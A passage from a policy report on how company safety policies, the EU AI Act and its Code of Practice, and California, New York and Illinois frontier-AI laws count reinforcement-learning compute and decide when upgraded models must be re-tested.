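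A review before internal use covers much of what a release gate misses. For RL upgrades, though, it works only if each substantially retrained version goes back to the research stage. Otherwise, a model that employees already use could become much more capable without another review. OpenAI said that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, so the group's involvement is not automatic.

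None of this brings back compute multiples. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. But the company has become interested in perplexity, another general measure of progress, which tracks how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, reports that OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. OpenAI proposes perplexity as one way to tell when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity is pretraining loss on a different scale, so the other tests used alongside it would have to detect most of the gain from an RL run.

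## The EU AI Act: counting RL towards a threshold and a one-third rule for modified models

By February 2026 all three companies had given up their compute multiples, but the European Union still uses compute in its AI Act. A developer whose model passes a fixed amount of training compute must assess and reduce serious risks for as long as the model exists. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own if the modification exceeds a second compute threshold. A voluntary code of practice, rather than either threshold, sets out when a developer should repeat its safety testing, based mainly on whether the model's capabilities have changed.

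### What counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models that rival the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

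The word "cumulative" brings post-training compute into the count. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL is not listed but fits the description. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, make clear that RL counts. Under them, developers should include "any compute directly contributing to parameter updates" and, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

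The Commission also answered most of the accounting questions that RL raises:

| Use of compute | Treatment in the cumulative count |
|---|---|
| Updating the model on its own attempts | Include |
| Generating training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Include |
| Pretraining a base model whose parameters the new model starts from | Include |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | May leave out |
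| Training a teacher whose outputs the model learns from | May leave out |
| Training a reward model or value model | May leave out |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | May leave out |

The attempts a model makes during RL are best treated as non-public training data, so the developer should count the compute used to generate them. The Commission did not mention the compute used to score those attempts with a reward model, but its general rule suggests counting that too. The amount can matter, since the grader accounted for 12.7% of the RL cost of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6.

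Excluding teacher models has a larger effect. DeepSeek would have to count V3-Base's pretraining towards R1, because R1 started from that model's parameters. But it could leave out R1-Zero's RL and R1's first RL stage, because both trained earlier models that generated training examples for the final one. This avoids double counting, but it also lets a student model stay below 10²⁵ FLOP however much RL went into its teacher.

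### A threshold that a model crosses once

R1 would not have crossed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and adding RL at 20% of that, Epoch AI's early estimate, gives 4.0 × 10²⁴. To reach the threshold, DeepSeek would have had to use about twice as much compute for RL as for pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, at an estimated 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, had probably reached it before any reasoning training. Counting RL changes the outcome only for a model that is already close to the threshold. For example, if pretraining took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, RL using just over 11% of that amount would be enough to cross it.

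A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main pretraining run starts and, if the estimate is below 10²⁵ FLOP, to keep tracking it throughout the model's life. Tracking matters for RL because a developer can decide on a large RL run long after pretraining has finished. Once a model is over the threshold, further RL does not change its classification, however much compute it adds.

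The compute threshold creates only a presumption, so a model below 10²⁵ FLOP can still fall under the strict rules if it is as capable as the most advanced models. R1 scored about as well as o1, which would have been a reasonable argument for applying those rules to it. The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, which include its size, training data, compute and the kinds of input and output it handles. But under the 2025 guidelines, only the compute tests oblige a developer to notify the Commission. With a model like R1, the Commission would have to notice the jump in capabilities itself or act on an alert from its scientific panel.

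A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt. If the Commission agrees and the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again. A successful RL run could therefore trigger a re-evaluation of an exempted model, regardless of how much compute the run used.

As training runs get larger, more companies tend to cross a fixed threshold. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led work on the code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks alongside it.

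### The one-third rule

Many European businesses adapt existing models instead of training their own. A Commission spokesperson says in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened" with all the obligations. Heim and Koessler had raised the same concern when they advised against counting post-training in legal thresholds.

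The European Commission treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is that the modification uses more than "a third of the training compute of the original model". The new provider's duties, such as documenting training data, normally cover only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

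If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold replaces the ratio. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. The lower threshold is based on 10²³ FLOP because the Commission uses that amount as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

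Suppose a third party had added reasoning to V3 through RL. A third of V3's compute is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table varies the amount of RL and assumes that V3 does not have systemic risk:

| RL as a share of pretraining | RL compute (FLOP) | More than a third, counting all RL? | More than a third, counting updates only? | More than the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (low end of the range from DeepSeek's settings) | 6.6 × 10²¹ | No | No | No |
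| 2% (high end of that range) | 6.6 × 10²² | No | No | Yes |
| 5% | 1.7 × 10²³ | No | No | Yes |
| 20% (Epoch AI's early estimate) | 6.6 × 10²³ | No | No | Yes |
| 40% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | Yes |

At 5% or 20%, the third party would not become the provider, even if its RL improved the model as much as DeepSeek's did. To reach a third of V3's compute, it would have to generate and train on about 3.7 trillion tokens, at least 17 times as many as DeepSeek's settings imply for R1-Zero.

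Whether the 40% case exceeds the one-third threshold depends on how training compute is defined. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define it as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which arguably excludes generating the attempts. Generation makes up about a quarter of RL's operations, so leaving it out reduces 40% to 30%, and a company could defend either figure.

The fallback makes a bigger difference. It would not apply to V3, whose pretraining compute is easy to estimate from published figures. But if the developer of a similar model had kept those figures secret, a third party would become the model's provider after adding RL equal to only 1% of its pretraining compute. The modifier's duties can therefore depend on how much the original developer published. If the Commission designated that similar model as having systemic risk, the fallback would rise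 a hundredfold to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the model's entire pretraining compute.

Real modifications fall both above and below the one-third threshold. DeepSeek's distillation of R1's reasoning into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B would have taken around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming two or three passes over the examples, which is below even the lower fallback threshold. Nvidia's RL stage for Llama-Nemotron Ultra also used far less than a third of the compute behind Meta's original model. Cursor contributed 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which is nearly six times the original model's compute if the other 15% was all Moonshot's.

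The rule would cover Cursor because of how much training it did, but not two modifications that produced strong reasoning models with little compute. The criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines require an assessment of each case, so the European Commission could still find that a small RL run had made a significant change. In practice, companies will probably rely on the number. The Commission's *General FAQ* encourages this by stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute.

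The Commission explains its choice of a relative test more clearly than its choice of one third. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. For the one-third level, the Commission states an "expectation" that a modification of this size will change the model significantly, but cites no experiments. A pool of experts set up by its Joint Research Centre advised it on classifying general-purpose models, but the guidelines do not specify what those experts contributed to the one-third figure. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test, and that more may do so as the compute used for modifications grows.

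The Commission also reasons that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risks. This implies that it should be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones, which was doubtful before reasoning models but is more realistic now that methods like DeepSeek's are public and a tester can try them. A gap remains for models below 10²⁵ FLOP. If V3's developer has no systemic-risk duties and a third party adds reasoning with 5% more compute, neither company has to assess whether the result is dangerous, unless the Commission classifies one of the models as having systemic risk.

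### RL by the original developer

The one-third test does not apply to a developer's own upgrades. The final guidelines make this explicit, as the law firm Orrick points out in *EU Commission* (2025), which compares them with the draft. A model's lifecycle begins with its main pretraining run, and anything the original provider does to it afterwards, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model. R1 and V3 would therefore count as one model for DeepSeek.

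This definition stops a developer from presenting an RL upgrade as a new model to restart the compute count. It also affects deadlines. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission extends that transition to their entire lifecycle. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base. If that is right, a literal reading would treat GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a later version of a 2024 model and give OpenAI until 2027 to comply. The Commission might well reject that reading for such a large change.

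Providers of models with systemic risk must assess risk continuously. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. It leaves the details to the code of practice.

### The Code of Practice's triggers

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they are meeting the systemic-risk duties. Signing the code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

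The code has two levels of testing. The first is "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which signatories run at trigger points that they choose and must justify. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used to answer questions, or the tools and permissions given to the model. The code doesn't set a multiple of compute that triggers testing, so a signatory could choose a doubling of compute, the end of every RL run, or both.

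Signatories must complete a full assessment before a model first goes on the market. After that, they must update their Model Report, the safety document they give to the EU's AI Office, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case that the risks are acceptable has been "materially undermined". One example is a material change in capabilities "through further post-training". An update requires another full assessment, though signatories can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. If they have deliberately changed a model, they must finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change.

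An upgrade like the one from V3 to R1 would therefore need a full assessment before release if V3 had systemic risk, however few operations the RL took. As with Google DeepMind's rule, it is hard to decide what is "material". But a signatory must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold. It must also describe the techniques it plans to use on the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. A developer planning a large RL run should therefore have told the AI Office something about it beforehand.

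The code also requires signatories to update the Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, unless the model has not changed since the last report, a more capable one is due on the market in less than a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register about an earlier draft of the code, criticised six-monthly reporting on adherence as "not risk-based". It argued that the reports would divert safety researchers into writing redundant documents, and that updates should follow major shifts in a model's risk profile. The final code requires regular reviews of a company's safety framework only every 12 months, and the exceptions to the six-month rule remove much of the redundant work. If updates were required only after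 major shifts, the system would depend on developers noticing them.

### When one model's assessment covers another

The code's "similarly safe or safer" test relies on the same inference as compute triggers, that an older model's assessment still covers a newer one. Samwald and colleagues first restrict the reference model to one that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or one for which the AI Office has received a report after a full assessment found its risks acceptable. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable.

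A new model then has to pass a comparison for each systemic risk:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that kind of harm.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in design, capabilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

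The developer must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information.

R1 would almost certainly fail if V3 were the reference for weapons risks, because it scored 12.4 points higher than V3 on GPQA Diamond. Gemini 3.6 Flash would have difficulty passing on loss of control, which in the code includes AI that improves other AI, because it scored 21 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in machine learning engineering.

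Requiring every relevant score to stay level is much stricter than averaging many tests. The baseline is also harder to change than under Anthropic's current policy, because a newly released model becomes a reference only after a full assessment. The rule is weaker for older models, because one released before July 2025 can become a reference without undergoing the code's full assessment if the signatory has no reason to think it unsafe.

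### How OpenAI applies the code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the code and a Californian law. Much of its rule on Model Reports follows the code closely. OpenAI will update a report after a new risk assessment if, for example, further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities.

OpenAI's rule is looser in two ways. The code requires an update every six months unless an exception applies, while OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its reports every six months. The code's first exception applies when capabilities "have not changed", while OpenAI's applies when they "have not materially changed". A modest improvement from RL could therefore end the code's exception but not OpenAI's. Several such improvements would still count together, because OpenAI compares the model with its state at the last update.

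OpenAI is also less definite about light tests. It "may from time to time" run them at trigger points that "may include" the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that the model's risk profile has materially changed. The framework sets no compute multiple or interval for these tests and does not mention the end of an RL run. The second trigger requires OpenAI to suspect a change before it runs the test that would detect it. OpenAI's newer process for reviewing individual RL runs could fill this gap, but it is not part of the framework.

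METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how specific a company's testing triggers could be. Its imaginary developer runs light tests at every twofold rise in effective compute, after each post-training phase, and before giving the model new tools or letting more teams use it. The post-training trigger would apply to an RL run of any size, and a company could easily tell whether it had missed a test. METR offers this as example language and does not recommend it as sufficient, and it left a blank for the developer to justify the trigger points.

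### Who holds the figures, and how accurate they must be

Developers hold the compute figures, and when a model crosses the threshold, they report its compute to the Commission to two significant figures, as in 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how they estimated it. An RL stage that used 1% of the total compute usually wouldn't change the reported figure.

The European Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. That margin is reasonable for a threshold that most leading models far exceed, but it is loose for the one-third rule, which divides one estimate by another. If the modifier's true compute is 30% above its estimate and the original developer's is 30% below, the true ratio is 1.3/0.7, or 1.86 times the calculated one. If the errors are reversed, it is 0.54 times the calculated one. A calculated 20% could therefore be anything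 from 11% to 37%, and any result between about 18% and 62% could be on the wrong side of a third.

The guidelines offer two standard methods for estimating compute, and both need care with RL. The first multiplies the number of chips by running time, peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. DeepSeek reported R1-Zero's GPU-hours, but outsiders don't know that share, so their estimates can differ by a factor of about twenty. DeepSeek could determine the correct figure from its logs.

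The second method is 6 × parameters × tokens, which leaves out the compute for generating attempts. The Commission recommends it only for some dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters. Applying it to all 671 billion of V3's parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require changes, powers that outsiders lacked under the companies' voluntary policies. It can therefore check a developer's count of RL compute, which Epoch AI could not do for DeepSeek. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Because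 the Commission must protect trade secrets, the public learns much less, and a company that modifies a model may still have to guess how much compute the original used.

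## United States laws: compute thresholds that name RL, and tests based on company size

American laws set their main compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. The figure appeared in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required some developers to report to the federal government. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the same threshold in laws that explicitly count RL toward it. All three states impose their most extensive duties only on companies with high revenue.

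### The executive order's threshold

The order, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and other flaws. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to "any model that was trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

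The clause did not mention fine-tuning or RL. A developer could have read "trained" as covering every stage or only the run that produced the base model. Elsewhere, the order defined dual-use models to include those that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks well, so its drafters expected later changes to affect risk. But they did not say whether the compute for those changes counted. The ambiguity made little difference while fine-tuning used so little compute.

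Another clause avoided the problem by requiring companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Running at a third of that speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 35 days, whether for pretraining or RL. The government would have learned how much training a company could do, but not what any run had added to a model.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. His 2026 Executive Order 14409 creates a category of "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 order is meant to expand voluntary national security oversight without formal licensing.

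### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A company can become a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training with the intention of using that much compute, so a decision to add a large RL run to an existing base model can bring the company under the law.

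The table compares two hypothetical models with DeepSeek-R1, using 2% for R1's RL, the high end of the range that fits DeepSeek's reported settings:

| Model | Pretraining (FLOP) | RL (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Total / pretraining | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ (20%) | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | 1.20 | Yes |
| Model B | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ (100%) | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.00 | No |
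| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²² (2%) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.02 | No |

Model A crosses the threshold only because the law counts RL. Model B stays below it, although it had more than twice as much RL as A and its total compute doubled. Including RL makes the compute count complete, but compute doesn't measure capability, so these figures don't show which model is more dangerous. A's RL might have improved only its prose, while B's might have made it an expert hacker. R1 scored about as well as o1 in mathematics and coding with about 3% of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

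The amount of RL needed to cross the threshold depends on the size of the pretraining run. Model A needs RL compute equal to 18% of its pretraining compute, Model B needs 150%, and DeepSeek's V3 would need about 29 times its pretraining compute.

Model A's status also depends on details the statute doesn't specify. Generating attempts takes about a quarter of RL's operations, and excluding those operations lowers A's total to 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold. The most natural reading of the law includes them, but California's statute lacks detailed rules on synthetic data and reward models like the European Commission's. The phrase "other material modifications" suggests that a developer could leave out minor ones, which matters for a company like Cursor that releases small RL updates several times a day.

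### "Substantially modified" models

Once a model is above the compute threshold, California's law also covers changes to it, however little compute they took. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Smaller companies need only give basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A "large frontier developer", which has annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

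The statute does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model meets that description. The company therefore sets its own trigger, much as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do in their voluntary policies, but it must now by law follow its framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

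This could discourage precise triggers. A company that promised in its framework to test every three months and finished three days late, as Anthropic did under its first policy, could face a penalty. If it had promised to test "when capabilities change significantly", the attorney general would have a much harder time proving a violation.

The reporting duty does not cover models that a company uses only internally. For those, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. An internal RL upgrade would appear in these summaries only if the developer had assessed the risks of using it.

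A successor model can also fall outside the reporting duty by using less compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then replaces it with a better one trained with 7 × 10²⁵. (OpenAI probably also used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.) The new model would not be a frontier model, so it would need no transparency report. The company would still be a frontier developer because of the older model, but its safety framework would only have to cover its frontier models.

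Lawmakers narrowed the scope of SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. Among other changes, they excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them.

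### New York and Illinois

New York's test originally combined compute with cost. Under the 2025 bill, a frontier model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using compute that cost more than $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The bill's duties applied to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

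Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, known as the RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. By then she and legislative leaders had agreed to replace the cost thresholds with a revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model almost exactly as California's law does, including the clause on RL. The amendment reduces the number of companies with the additional duties of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

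Revenue thus replaced spending on compute as New York's test of a developer's size, but a company must still have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The change could matter for a well-funded start-up. A start-up that had spent $300 million on a frontier model, including a large RL run, but earned $50 million in the past year would have met the original test for a large developer. It does not meet the new one, so it need not publish a safety framework. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose best model was Model B would have no duties under either version.

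Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the other two states' laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law's main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers. California's legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53.

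The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate engrossed before the bill became law, would give auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work. The auditors would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its duties. They could therefore check whether a company had followed its own rule for deciding when a model was "substantially modified", but not whether the rule was good.

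| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, including RL | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Every 3 months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Same as New York in the engrossed bill |
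| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later.

The state laws are less clear than the EU's rules about companies that modify someone else's model. If the original training run counts towards the total, even a tiny RL run on a model already above 10²⁶ FLOP produces another frontier model. California's definition of a frontier developer suggests that the modifier must itself have used that much compute, but the wording is awkward. A draft amendment from the Illinois General Assembly addressed modifiers and would have relieved the original developer of responsibility for an unaffiliated company's version. The definition in the engrossed bill omits that clause.

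### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. As an illustration, they proposed covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

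Ball and Ramakrishnan's case relies heavily on reasoning models. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Supporters of the bill had expected the threshold to capture the next generation of leading models, but o1 improved through RL and longer thinking rather than a huge increase in pretraining. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered the smaller o1-mini almost certain to fall below the threshold, though it outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding. They added that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those areas only a few months later.

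Longer thinking creates a separate problem because it improves a model's answers without further training. Even a complete count of training compute would not reflect that gain.

They also doubted that lawmakers could define training compute well enough for a legal trigger. If a model kept learning after release, counting all the compute used to run it would make the total enormous. A developer might also use one model to discover a better training method and then train a stronger successor with less compute, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the first model's compute counted towards the second. States could decide these questions differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's did not. Companies would also have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

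SB 53, which the governor signed nearly three months after Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper appeared, addresses part of this criticism. They used "training compute" to mean compute spent before RL and other post-training, but SB 53 counts those stages too. However, they cited industry estimates that post-training took 10–20% of the total training budget. At those shares, including post-training raises the compute count by only 11–25%, which matters only for a model already close to the threshold.

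Replacing compute with a direct test of dangerous capabilities would also have a drawback, because developers would have a reason not to look for abilities that would bring them under regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought regulation should help society discover such abilities, so whether it applies should not depend on a company having already found them.

The main advantage of their approach for re-testing is that nobody has to decide whether an RL upgrade is a new model. A covered company might have to disclose important new capabilities regularly. In between, it might also have to report any major decision likely to bring a substantial capability gain, whether it called it a new model, an update or a new form of training. This would cover R1-style upgrades without counting their FLOP. But someone would still have to judge which gains were "substantial", as under Anthropic's current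 policy.

### Compute as a first filter

Compute can still serve as a first filter, as the Frontier Model Forum suggested, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas capability tests require a model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted that laws often rely on proxies and that nobody had devised a better trigger based on a technical property of models.

Missing a dangerous model is more serious than requiring an unnecessary assessment of a harmless one, and RL that uses little compute makes such misses more likely. As training runs grow, this risk falls, but the threshold also covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

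A spending threshold can also miss cheap RL. DeepSeek's reported costs for pretraining V3 and post-training R1 total less than $6 million. The company's full research budget was certainly larger, but a developer could produce a strong reasoning model without spending $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledged that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to companies behind the frontier, and said they had no very good answer for regulating those risks. They were less worried that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries, because courts and regulators have ways to treat related firms as one.

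Their sample definition of covered research would also be hard to apply because it depends partly on whether a company aims to build models with reasoning abilities comparable to typical human cognition. This difficulty could matter for a company near the $1 billion limit, but not for one that spends as much as OpenAI.

California's criteria for revising its definitions favour simple tests that companies can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Annual revenue does well on all three counts, but it doesn't show which model a company should test or when. Training compute at least identifies a model, though outsiders may struggle to verify the RL portion, as the early estimates for R1-Zero showed.

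Ball and Ramakrishnan also described a hybrid that would use compute to identify companies and then regulate their wider activities. For example, a law could apply safety duties to all the models of any developer that had trained at least one above 10²⁶ FLOP. They called this a possible "intermediate step" towards a trigger based on companies. Such a law would cover Model B if its developer had also trained Model A, whereas under SB 53 Model B would still need no transparency report.

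## Measuring post-training gains as equivalent compute

The laws and company policies described so far either count training operations, which misses most of what RL adds, or leave someone to judge whether a change is "material", "significant" or "substantial". Researchers have tried to measure the gain itself by estimating how much extra pretraining compute would have improved the model by the same amount. That figure is the g in the buffer condition from the first section, k × g ≤ b. It would also be the metric for post-training improvements that Anthropic said in 2025 it did not yet have.

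### From a test score to a multiple of compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* calls this figure the compute-equivalent gain and gives four steps for finding it:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute and the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to score p*.
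4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

The third step is the hardest because a developer rarely has a model trained with exactly C′. The tester therefore estimates C′ from a curve fitted to baseline models, as with effective compute based on task scores. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, gaining Δ points for every F-fold increase, an improvement of δ points is equivalent to multiplying compute by F^(δ/Δ).

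In one of the paper's examples, a model that checks solutions to maths problems became about 8 points more accurate when it was trained on human judgements of each reasoning step instead of only the final answer. A model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 72%, 20 points above the smaller model's 52%. The improvement was therefore equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute. If the larger model had scored 68%, the same 8 points would have been equivalent to 14 times the compute, so the estimate depends on the baseline as much as on the improvement.

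The paper applied this method to published results from before reasoning models. Most improvements came out above fivefold and some above twentyfold, usually for less than 1% of the pretraining compute:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
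| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 maths solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Human demonstrations, then RL from human preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; over 130 on some language tests; none on many others | 0.3% | Unchanged |

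InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, is the closest of these to a modern RL run. Depending on the test, the equivalent-compute gain from its training would have been either about a thousand times the threshold of a fourfold trigger or too small to exceed it.

A multiple can also be huge because extra pretraining hardly helps on that test, so matching even a modest improvement would take far more compute. The estimate for step-by-step prompting came from a family of models whose largest model had too little training data for its size. The paper's repeat calculation with newer models gave a smaller multiple, between 1.2 and 2, on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger baseline model did worse than the smaller one, and the formula gave a meaningless result of 0.05.

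Sampling error also makes these estimates uncertain. In the first section's hypothetical example, baseline models gained 10 points for each fourfold increase in compute. On a test of 200 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of about 7 points either way, which corresponds to a factor of 4^0.7, or 2.6, in compute. A gain estimated at fourfold could therefore be anywhere from 1.5-fold to about 10-fold, even with a perfect baseline curve.

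Controlled experiments remove some of this doubt. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes training a smaller version of GPT-2 (about 165 million parameters) with and without particular algorithmic changes, and comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss. But loss doesn't capture most gains from RL, and small experiments can mislead because some changes help more at large scale.

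The dependence on scale also makes the definition ambiguous. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes better software as shifting the curve of capability against compute to the left. If the curve shifts by the same factor everywhere, the compute saved in reaching the old score equals the extra compute an unimproved model would need to reach the new one. If the improvement works better on large models, the two figures differ. A re-testing rule needs the extra-compute figure, because the concern is how far the new model has moved beyond the tested one.

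### An estimate for reasoning training

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the method to reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and estimated pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterparts. They estimated that it would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

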